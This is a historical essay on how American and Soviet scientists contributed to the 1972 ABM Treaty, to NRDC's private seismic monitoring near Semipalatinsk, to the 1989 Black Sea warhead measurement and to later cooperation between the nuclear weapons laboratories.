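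### From Udaipur to the Study Group

American scientists and strategists developed these arguments at home, and officials were using them with Soviet diplomats before Pugwash discussed them in India. Timerbaev dates the first official approach to 16 January 1964, when William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, talked to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Nazarkin (2021), citing Dobrynin's memoirs, says Foster proposed that both countries give up ABMs.

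The Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, opened later that month. Ruina, who had recently left the Pentagon's research agency, argued there for a ban on defensive systems. Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, recalled almost four years later that his side had not even thought the proposal worth analysing. They assumed nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive weapons. He said that after the destruction of the Second World War, they could not have put such an idea to the Soviet public, or even to themselves.

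Millionshchikov seems to have changed his mind fairly quickly. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the main scholarly study of these contacts, argues that he was more sympathetic by the end of 1964, after further informal talks with Americans. The evidence comes from two American scientists who met him before and after the change. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel also traces the Soviet shift to conversations in 1964, and says that Millionshchikov and the fusion physicist Artsimovich later helped to persuade their government.

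The Study Group, which began in June 1964, suited this kind of argument better than a Pugwash conference, where dozens of people from many countries had a long agenda. In the Study Group, a few Americans could return to the same question with the same Soviet colleagues, ask about their earlier objections, and try again. But few of the Soviet scientists would have met the Americans without Pugwash. Garwin, who went to Moscow with the group, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it met in places including the Presidium of the Soviet Academy.

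At the group's meeting in December 1967, Doty regretted that the two sides had not been in very close contact for the past three years. Cleveland's statement to NATO in March 1967 suggests that Soviet views had changed little, if at all. He said that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the Western arguments at Pugwash and elsewhere for some years, and had understood them well enough to publish rebuttals.

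### Inside the foreign ministry

Soviet diplomats were meanwhile reaching their own conclusions. Timerbaev's superior, Kirill Novikov, thought that defending the whole country was virtually impossible and that trying would only provoke the Americans into building more missiles. In late 1965 or early 1966 Gromyko, the foreign minister, drew on the American proposals that Timerbaev had collected when he asked the Politburo for a thorough review of ABM policy. Before signing the request, he crossed out its three-month deadline.

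The request caused an uproar. Aleksandr Shchukin, a leading advocate of the Soviet ABM system and a senior scientist at the commission that oversaw military industry, called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out Washington on limiting ABMs and offensive weapons together. Foster was not enthusiastic about combining the two.

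The Americans accepted the combination the following winter. On 4 January 1967 President Johnson discussed ABMs with Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, and the military chiefs. Wiesner, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York also attended, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), so scientists who had advised two earlier presidents were still being consulted in Washington. McNamara doubted that an American system would work, be worth the money or do much for deterrence, according to a U.S. State Department history. Two weeks later Dobrynin reported that Moscow would listen to proposals as long as they covered offensive weapons as well as defences.

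### Kosygin at Glassboro

Johnson and the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, probably written in early 1968, summarises what they said about missiles. Kosygin denied that ABMs were the root of the problem and blamed the unreasonable growth of offensive weapons. He was shocked by a recent speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of taking a commercial approach. He would agree with McNamara only if the whole arms race were considered.

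McNamara replied that he wanted limits on both kinds of weapon. Two days later Kosygin still complained that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences, and Johnson again denied it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kosygin also doubted that talks could achieve much while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Kosygin may have understood the American argument but disliked it. Earlier that year he had told British ministers, who were making the same case, that he fully understood the technicalities and costs of ABMs. The United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, so a ban on defences alone would have preserved the American lead. In August, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, felt he had to assure Dobrynin that preserving this lead was not the purpose.

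In the same conversation, Dobrynin said that a diplomat could hardly win this debate in Moscow, because opponents of an agreement could raise all kinds of technical points that a diplomat was unable to dispute. Thompson understood these opponents to be the Soviet military. Artsimovich or Millionshchikov could have disputed those points, which is probably the best argument that the government needed its scientists. But Dobrynin also said that he had found a private talk with McNamara much more convincing than McNamara's presentation at Glassboro, so scientists were not the only people who could make the case well.

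### Three days in Moscow

By the autumn the Soviet side wanted to revive the Study Group. On 2 October Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara that he and his colleagues had an invitation to Moscow for 28 to 30 December. They had heard that Kosygin had approved the idea, and that official talks probably could not begin before the American election of 1968 but scientists could start private technical talks at once. Doty assured McNamara that the group always kept Washington closely informed, and asked whom it should deal with at the Pentagon.

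The travellers met American officials on 5 December. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all of the group thought they could be most useful by getting the Soviet government to official talks.

Doty brought Wiesner, Ruina, Long, George Rathjens, Kissinger and Benjamin Brown, the group's secretary. Long was still a member of PSAC, and Rathjens worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that served the Pentagon. Artsimovich, Kapitsa, Emelyanov and Shchukin were among those who joined Millionshchikov on the Soviet side. The American record describes Shchukin as a member of an electrotechnical institute in Leningrad, while the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies him as a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission.

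Several other people sat at the back and did not speak. According to the Archive, they included General Sergei Sokolov, the first deputy defence minister, and Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov of the General Staff. They also included another deputy head of the Military-Industrial Commission, a foreign ministry official and a KGB colonel from the Academy. Soviet delegates were used to having minders, but the government probably wanted to do more than watch its scientists if it sent a first deputy defence minister.

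The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) records the debate in detail. Doty explained that each side tended to overestimate the other's plans and overreact to them. Ruina described the light ABM system the United States had just decided to build, which was meant mainly to stop a small Chinese attack and would be useless against a Soviet one. Soviet work on ABMs had nevertheless made it hard for the system's American opponents to stop it.

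Shchukin asked whether ABMs had caused the Americans to develop missiles with several warheads. Rathjens said they had, and that it was already happening with Poseidon, a new submarine missile. This gave the first American argument a real example from the Americans' own weapons programme. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, was only partly convinced. He thought engineers would go on improving missiles whatever the other side did about defence, although he accepted that defences could affect how many missiles a country built. Shchukin agreed with him and repeated that defence was perfectly moral at every level of armament.

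The Soviet participants did become more willing to discuss limits on missile defences. Millionshchikov had put "ways of reducing" ABM systems and keeping them "thin" on the agenda, and when Wiesner asked whether he really wanted to discuss this, he said yes. At Udaipur, by contrast, the Soviet participants had refused to analyse the subject. Shchukin was less impressed by thin systems. He said a defence that did not affect the balance would be a cobweb and would protect nobody.

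But Millionshchikov and his colleagues also thought that the Americans had changed. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the foreign ministry, was pleased to hear them discuss offence and defence together, which was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Millionshchikov also welcomed this. In his discussion paper, Wiesner accepted that earlier American proposals had dealt only with defences and that treating both together, as the Soviets preferred, was the practical way forward. The scientists had moved closer partly because the Americans adopted a Soviet condition, which Washington had already accepted in an official message in January 1967.

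The Americans had less success getting information. Doty asked whether the Soviet Union would stop building missiles at some level if the United States held its own forces steady. Millionshchikov replied with general remarks about confidence and about Vietnam, which had taken up the whole second day. Rathjens asked what a puzzling defensive system near Tallinn was for and why the Soviet Union was developing missiles that could fly into orbit. The record contains no answer to either of his questions.

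Millionshchikov was also careful about promising to take anything to his government. He explained that if he recommended these ideas to a Soviet leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not want to be unable to answer. The meeting ended with a list of questions for further study, which he and Doty later revised to eleven. The first was whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on ABMs.

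### The treaty

On 1 July 1968 the American and Soviet governments announced that they would negotiate limits on both offensive missiles and missile defences. Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the talks did not begin until late 1969. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

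The treaty banned missile defences covering a country's whole territory. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each, and the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

Kissinger, who by 1972 was Nixon's national security adviser, had attended the December 1967 meeting but talked mainly about Vietnam. The National Security Archive writes that Nixon's officials valued the treaty as a way to check the Soviet nuclear threat. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, prepared them for critics who would say that the Americans were getting a "worthless" defence of their missiles and a "useless" one of Washington, while Soviet offensive forces remained a threat. The critics had a point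 about offensive forces, since the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. Limiting defences had removed one reason to build more warheads, but both countries had others.

### How far the evidence goes

Evangelista argues that American scientists persuaded Soviet ones, that the Soviet scientists reached their leaders, and that the leaders changed policy as a result, but the evidence is weaker for each successive claim.

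There is fairly strong evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. Besides the accounts of the two Americans who knew Millionshchikov, there is a letter that a group of Soviet scientists sent to the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, they credited American physicists with a key role in convincing senior Soviet physicists that defences were futile and would stimulate the arms race. The Soviet scientists who wrote the letter had a reason to remind the Americans of their earlier arguments, because President Reagan had announced a new missile defence programme in 1983 and they wanted American scientists to oppose it. They dated the persuasion to the late 1960s rather than to 1964. This fits the December 1967 record better, because Millionshchikov was open to limits by then but still cautious.

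Some Soviet scientists came to oppose ABMs without Pugwash, including Sakharov, whom the state kept away from the meetings. American criticism of ABMs was also available in print, including a long article by Bethe and Garwin in the March 1968 *Scientific American*. But Sakharov was unusually independent. A more conventional scientist might have dismissed an article written for Americans as an attempt to keep an American advantage, and been more willing to believe someone like Wiesner, whom he had known for years and could question in person.

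There is moderate evidence that the scientists' views reached the leadership. Kosygin apparently approved the December meeting, and generals and officials listened to the discussion. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, whose advice Soviet leaders respected, gave the visitors lunch. He argued for deterrence at an important official discussion of offensive missiles. Evangelista also describes a 1967 conference where a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the disagreement came to the leaders' attention.

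There is almost no record of a scientist urging Brezhnev or Kosygin to limit ABMs. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994) reports that Evangelista had worked in the Soviet archives, but that they held less than one might hope. The lack of records doesn't prove much, since Soviet leaders made such decisions in secret and often in conversation.

The evidence that scientists caused the change of policy is weak and rests mostly on timing and access. Respected Soviet scientists adopted the American argument and could reach the leaders, who then agreed to a treaty. Soviet officials also began to justify limits on ABMs in terms of strategic stability, as the Americans did. They may have believed this argument or found it useful for negotiating with Washington.

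### Other reasons to sign

The simplest alternative explanation is that the Soviet system did not work. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, of the US National Security Council staff, judged that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm Moscow's defences. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) adds that the system's designers had prepared it for only six or seven incoming missiles. Leaders who knew this would have given up very little by signing the treaty. But they may still have hoped that later systems would work better, and Shchukin's remarks in December 1967 show that at least one influential adviser still believed in the principle of missile defence.

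Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control agreement with the United States for its own sake. That probably would not have been enough to make them limit missile defences if they had expected to have a good nationwide defence soon. But if their engineers had already given up on one, an ABM treaty was a way to improve relations while losing little.

The American decision to build a missile defence system gave Soviet leaders another motive to accept limits. Until September 1967, the United States was asking the Soviet Union to stop work on a defence when it had not yet decided to build its own. After that, the Soviet Union could get something in return, because a treaty would also limit the American system, which might well turn out to be better. Soviet leaders could see this benefit without accepting any theory about deterrence.

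Soviet leaders could also have learned the theory from American officials. Foster raised it with Dobrynin before the Udaipur conference, McNamara explained it to Kosygin in person, and American negotiators repeated it once the official talks began. Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect that these officials were trying to protect an American lead, so the scientists may have been easier to trust. But the two channels were not very separate. Doty told his hosts in Moscow that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, and officials had briefed the group before it left.

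How much credit the scientists deserve depends on what Soviet leaders and their technical advisers thought about missile defence around 1970. If the advisers were all pessimistic already, the leaders would probably have signed the ABM Treaty even if nobody had talked to them about strategic stability. If some advisers were still optimistic, scientists of equal standing had to argue against them, and Millionshchikov and Artsimovich were well placed to do so. The surviving evidence does not clearly favour either version, so even odds seem reasonable.

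An even chance that the contacts helped bring about the ABM Treaty would be enough to make them worthwhile, because private meetings cost little and the treaty was important. But it would not justify calling the treaty a proven success for Pugwash, as its supporters sometimes do. The scientists could have made an agreement more likely even if one would have been reached without them.

Researchers also chose this case because it looked like a success. It helps show how an American physicist's argument might reach a Soviet leader and how much such meetings might achieve at best, but it can't show how often they achieve anything. To learn that, one would have to count the subjects on which scientists met for years and governments did nothing. In December 1967, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov told the Study Group that governments had not yet carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

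## What happened when scientists measured each other's tests and the weapons laboratories met?

In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, less than 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site. They worked for a private environmental group, and the US government neither endorsed nor opposed the project. Two years later, on their governments' orders, serving weapons scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The private scientists had come surprisingly close to Soviet secrets. The weapons laboratories could do much more, but only as long as both governments allowed it.

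### An offer from Moscow

The private work depended on Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) traces his interest in arms control to Pugwash and the Study Group. He and Garwin discussed how each side might cut its arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then to 1,000. From 1982 he chaired the Soviet committee that met CISAC. He travelled to London with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

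On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda and argued that nobody could verify a halt. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov* (1997), Velikhov blamed Teller for inventing the verification problem, the theory that a country could muffle a test in a big hole. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Von Hippel was there and offered to look for Western backers.

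Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, independently had a similar idea. He had spent much of his career at NRDC helping its lawyers sue the government. He tells the story in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), part of a Columbia University collection. He had been trying to find out how many nuclear tests the United States had kept secret. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, had written a paper with a graph he had made less accurate for security reasons, but Cochran worked out the number from it.

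Cochran then realised that seismic stations outside the Nevada Test Site could detect small tests inside it. Nobody would pay for a project that monitored only American tests, so a colleague suggested monitoring tests in both countries. Cochran took the proposal to a workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel organised in Moscow in May 1986.

Before leaving, he and NRDC's chairman, the lawyer Adrian DeWind, briefed the State Department. John Whitehead, the deputy secretary, wrote back asking them to keep American policies in mind. They chose to treat this as approval. On 28 May DeWind and Velikhov signed an agreement for three seismic stations around the main test site in each country.

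Velikhov needed government approval, and von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that he sought it over a weekend before he signed. Cochran remembers him as a risk-taker who invited the Americans before he had all the permissions he needed and never got them all. When the Politburo discussed the plan, there was strong opposition to letting foreigners in without an equivalent American concession.

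### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

NRDC quickly raised half a million dollars from each of three foundations at a single meeting in New York, and Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, recruited a team. The team arrived in Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment and found that Velikhov was in hospital and that they could not go to Kazakhstan.

Cochran and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok negotiated a memorandum stating that "the recording of the tests of nuclear weapons is not necessary" to the research. This was an odd concession for a test-monitoring project, but it made little difference at the time because the Soviet Union wasn't testing. The officials relented, and on 9 July the team began work at Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the test site.

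The first seismometers stood on bare granite. The permanent ones were to go into boreholes about 100 metres deep at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, away from surface noise. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1986), they would be able to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. The group estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, who ran the stations, chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. A Norwegian array had shown the advantage of higher frequencies on 14 September 1979, when waves from a distant earthquake and a Soviet test of only half a kiloton arrived close together. The earthquake dominated the record between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the test stood out as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

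In September 1987 the two teams set off chemical explosions to test how well the stations worked, with three American congressmen and some reporters watching. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) lists the results in a table. Two charges of 9 tons registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. A charge of 20 tons blew out at the surface and registered only 2.7, so an observer who didn't know how the charges were buried would have guessed that it was the smallest.

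### What Washington held back

Velikhov and Cochran expected Soviet scientists to be in Nevada by November 1986, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. But the US government would let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring the size of large explosions. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who had publicly criticised the project, insisted on this condition.

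Washington wanted the Soviets to agree to better verification of an existing treaty on large tests, and NRDC complained that Washington was using the visas to press for this. The Soviet side replied, reasonably, that the seismologists were the wrong people to judge a weapons instrument. NRDC did not have its three stations around the Nevada site until April 1988, almost two years after the first one in Kazakhstan.

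But the government also helped by letting NRDC ship the seismometers to the Soviet Union and put stations on federal land, and DeWind's connections in the administration sped up the paperwork. A private group could raise money and hire scientists without official support, but it needed governments to approve exports of sensitive equipment and issue visas.

The project had an immediate effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the team reached Karkaralinsk, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, showed the first seismogram on the House floor. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

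In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that private organisations can achieve things politicians cannot. The first station supports their claim, since the two governments had failed to agree on anything similar for almost thirty years. The project is harder to credit with ending American tests. Congress forced a halt in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the main reason for developing new warheads had gone. The stations probably made a test ban easier to defend in the meantime. The US Air Force must have seen some value in them too, because it later took over their funding, and NRDC dropped out.

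Velikhov used the visits to answer other American accusations. In 1987 he took the congressmen to a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Pentagon believed was for directing missile defences. The visitors measured the spacing of its receivers and worked out that its wavelength was too long for that, so it had to be an early-warning radar. But the visit also drew attention to a real breach of the ABM Treaty, which allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outwards. This one was far inland. The Soviet government later admitted the violation and tore the radar down.

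### A warhead at Yalta

On the flight home from Nevada in the spring of 1988, Velikhov and Cochran decided that they would next measure a nuclear warhead on a ship. The Soviet Union wanted to limit American sea-launched cruise missiles, which could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe. American negotiators objected that nobody could tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspections.

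Von Hippel and Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, already had a joint group studying how far away a detector could be and still find a warhead. One Soviet academician had claimed distances of kilometres. The group calculated tens of metres, but nobody outside the two governments had been able to check this against a real weapon.

Velikhov obtained a Soviet nuclear warhead for the scientists to measure. Khariton, the scientific head of Arzamas-16, objected strenuously, but Gorbachev overruled him, according to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011). On 5 July 1989 the cruiser Slava anchored off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed missile in its sixteen launch tubes.

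Cochran had bought two portable germanium detectors, one of which broke on the journey. Each isotope of uranium and plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a germanium detector can measure precisely enough to identify the isotope. His team included Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, who had worked at Livermore a few years earlier, and a physicist from Brookhaven. They put the working detector on top of the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The Soviet hosts had told them the evening before that they could record for only ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. Cochran and Fetter collected about 24 minutes of data by adding some setup and calibration periods before the official count.

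The detector picked up uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of a nuclear weapon. In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated that the detector could probably have identified both from four metres away. It also picked up thallium-208, which showed that the Soviet Union had made the warhead's uranium from used reactor fuel.

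Soviet scientists ran most of the other experiments. The Kurchatov Institute flew helicopters past the ship with large neutron detectors and found the plutonium from about 70 metres. Two of the seven experiments failed. One detector, on a vessel alongside, could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel, and the other, on shore, was too far away. Cochran learned some months later that the helicopter system had begun as a way to spy on American warships, and his hosts at the institute showed him photographs of American sailors taken from close range.

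Both sides agreed that the instruments worked on a missile in its normal position. They also agreed that shielding could hide a warhead, so a detector alone could not prove that a ship carried none.

### What the measurement gave away

The US government had opposed the experiment. *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (Cochran, 1989) describes a State Department briefing that June where officials said the Navy feared a precedent. If Americans could measure a warhead on a Soviet cruiser, Soviet inspectors might ask to board American ships, which would undermine the Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons. The inspectors might also learn how American warheads were built.

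Fetter's analysis found no design details of military significance, and Cochran took this as an answer to the worry about design secrets. He thought engineers could protect the secrets further with an analyser that recorded only whether certain isotopes were present.

Later work made Khariton's objection look more reasonable. Cochran acknowledges that the Russian weapons laboratories disputed the conclusion. Scientists at Livermore then compared the published spectrum with a library of American warhead designs to find the best fit. Cochran heard that they had concluded the warhead was a two-stage "oralloy burner" (oralloy is highly enriched uranium). He did not think this harmed Soviet security, and he may well have been right. But a laboratory with secret designs for comparison had learned more from 24 minutes of data than the people who collected it had thought possible.

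A Livermore employee would have had little hope of joining Cochran's team while the U.S. government opposed the trip. Private scientists could go anyway because the ship was Soviet and the permission came from Moscow, but they could not arrange a return visit to an American warship.

They also had trouble persuading the Pentagon. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected Cochran's proposal to store short-range naval weapons on shore, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. In September 1991 President Bush ordered these weapons ashore without any verification, and Gorbachev did much the same a week later. The experiment may have made the idea more familiar, but Bush acted weeks after a failed coup in Moscow.

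### The 150-kiloton limit

Perle's visa condition related to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which prohibited underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, but both said they were observing it. The United States monitored Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union and repeatedly accused Moscow of exceeding the limit.

Seismologists estimate a test's yield from its magnitude, a number based on the size of the seismic waves. For explosions at one site, the magnitude *M* and the yield *Y* in kilotons roughly follow a formula of the kind the two sides had argued over in 1959:

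*M* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

The logarithm is to base 10, and seismologists find *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to explosions whose yields they know. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada but not of those at Semipalatinsk, where the rock is different. Semipalatinsk lies on old, stable crust, and P-waves from it lose less strength on the way to distant stations than waves from the geologically active western United States.

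Khalturin and colleagues give a formula for hard rock at each site:

- Semipalatinsk: *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*
- Nevada: *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Suppose a Soviet test registers magnitude 6.08. With the Semipalatinsk formula, log *Y* is (6.08 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about 2.17, which gives a yield of 149 kilotons. With the Nevada formula, log *Y* is (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or about 2.67, which gives 464 kilotons and makes a legal test appear to be about three times the limit.

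| Magnitude | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5 kilotons | 22 kilotons |
| 5.5 | 25 kilotons | 89 kilotons |
| 6.08 | 149 kilotons | 464 kilotons |

The same mistake would lead a Soviet analyst to underestimate American tests. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada would have a magnitude of about 5.68, for which the Semipalatinsk formula would give a yield of 44 kilotons.

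These extreme cases assume no correction for geology, but a partial correction could still produce a false accusation. If an American analyst had subtracted 0.2 from the magnitude, about half of what was necessary, the estimated yield of the same legal test would have been roughly 260 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that American officials had failed to allow properly for the difference between the sites, and that this had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. Evernden worked for the US Geological Survey and Marsh for Argonne National Laboratory, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

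Geology also helps settle an argument from the earlier test ban talks. In 1960 a Soviet delegation reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced the same seismic signal as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, who had worked out the big-hole theory, rejected this because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet claim understandable now that seismologists know how much the geology of the two regions differs. The measurement was apparently honest, but it had looked like a trick because the Soviets kept the details secret.

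### The laboratories' turn

Reagan's officials wanted to replace distant seismic estimates with measurements at the test site. Los Alamos had developed a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave destroys the cable as it moves along the hole, and scientists calculate the yield from the shock wave's speed. This avoids the uncertainty about how seismic waves travel thousands of kilometres through the Earth, but the host country has to let foreigners drill a hole next to its weapon.

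In 1987 the two governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats agree on procedures. They decided to try the competing methods on real explosions, one in each country, with both teams measuring each explosion. Shultz and Shevardnadze, the two foreign ministers, signed the agreement for this Joint Verification Experiment in Moscow in May 1988.

In January 1988 a Soviet delegation toured the Nevada Test Site, where the hosts raised the Soviet flag beside the American one. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows the delegation visiting a CORRTEX trailer from Los Alamos and watching workmen bundle cable in a demonstration arranged only for them. But in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade, who had a part in the negotiations, recalled that the presence of Soviet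 scientists caused tension at the site.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in September. The American test cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the instruments. One American told the newspaper that his side had never seen Soviet yields before, and that the rock samples they had brought home were their first Soviet geological data. Outsiders had previously had to infer the right formula for Semipalatinsk without yields or samples from the site.

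NRDC could not have obtained this information because its seismologists had worked well outside the test site, under a memorandum that played down recording weapons tests. The weapons scientists stood beside the test hole and compared readings with the people who had built the bomb.

The official experiment was not clearly the better measurement, though. Cochran says seismologists told him that their own estimates of the yields were more accurate than the laboratories', but he isn't sure they were right. CORRTEX can check the size of a test that the host has announced, but it cannot find a secret one, since a government that is cheating will not invite foreigners to drill beside its bomb. NRDC's stations addressed the harder problem of detecting secret tests, which a complete test ban would have to solve.

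Both countries ratified the Threshold Treaty in 1990, sixteen years after signing it. The weapons scientists deserve some credit, because their experiment settled the dispute that had delayed ratification. But van der Vink and Paine, in a history of the negotiations, argue that opponents of a complete ban had exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic methods in order to keep testing. Paine was hardly neutral, since he had worked with Markey on the House measure of 1986. Still, the geology supports part of his case, and American officials' own errors had helped create the dispute that the experiment settled.

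The participants tended to value the meetings more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* also quotes Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of Chelyabinsk-70, who remembered an American telling him that he could no longer imagine the two countries starting a war. Although such remarks are easy to make after a successful visit, these men had a practical use for the acquaintance three years later, when the Soviet Union fell apart.

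### From workshops to laboratories

Mikhailov had met the private scientists first. At the Moscow workshop in May 1986 he sat next to Velikhov and never spoke, and Cochran did not know who he was. From 1990 to 1993 NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists helped run a series of workshops on dismantling warheads, which Mikhailov attended as a senior official. Most of the Americans came from outside government, but the organisers also invited people from the weapons laboratories, such as Kidder.

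The largest result came from a conversation in Washington in October 1991. Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist acting as a private citizen, suggested to Mikhailov that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The American and Russian governments later agreed to the sale. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. The uranium supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. Von Hippel and colleagues think the money may have helped keep loose nuclear material off the black market.

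Another of the group's ideas failed at that stage. Ukraine had inherited thousands of Soviet warheads, and in December 1991 Cochran and Fetter went to Kyiv to propose that Americans and Russians jointly verify the dismantling. The Russian general responsible for warheads would agree only if the US government took part directly. According to Cochran, Washington refused because it did not want to let Russians near American warheads in return.

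By then the laboratories themselves were preparing to work together. President Bush was worried that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists might sell their knowledge to Iran or Iraq. In December 1991 James Watkins, the energy secretary, called a meeting with Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos. Hecker said he had been trying to get together with the Russians for several years, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Renewing ties among American and Russian nuclear scientists*. He suggested asking the Russian directors what it would take to keep their people at home.

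Both governments approved an exchange of visits for February 1992. Vladimir Belugin of Arzamas-16 and Vladimir Nechai of Chelyabinsk-70 came to Livermore and Los Alamos, and two weeks later Hecker and John Nuckolls of Livermore flew to the two closed cities. Hecker (2017) recalls that Khariton was waiting in the cold wind to welcome him when he stepped off the aeroplane at Arzamas-16. The Soviet state had kept Khariton away from Pugwash for more than thirty years, and he had tried to stop the measurement at Yalta less than three years earlier. He may not have changed his mind about secrecy, but this visit had his government's approval and his laboratory needed help.

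### Guarding the material

Much of the work after 1992 aimed to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium from theft. The laboratories needed to know how much they had, where it was and who could get to it. In early 1994 the Russian nuclear institutes met with the Americans at the Kurchatov Institute to discuss this. Jeffrey Hughes, a former Energy Department official who conducted the CNDSI Oral History Project interview with Cochran, remembers a demonstration a year or so later. Kurchatov and Argonne had fitted cameras and motion detectors in their uranium stores so that each side could see that the other's material had not moved.

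Scientists from the American laboratories also went to Russian plants to check the uranium that the United States was buying. Before the Russians cut it up and diluted it, the scientists could confirm that it came from warheads. Cochran agreed with Hughes that this achieved some of the verification he had proposed in Kyiv, though only for one deal.

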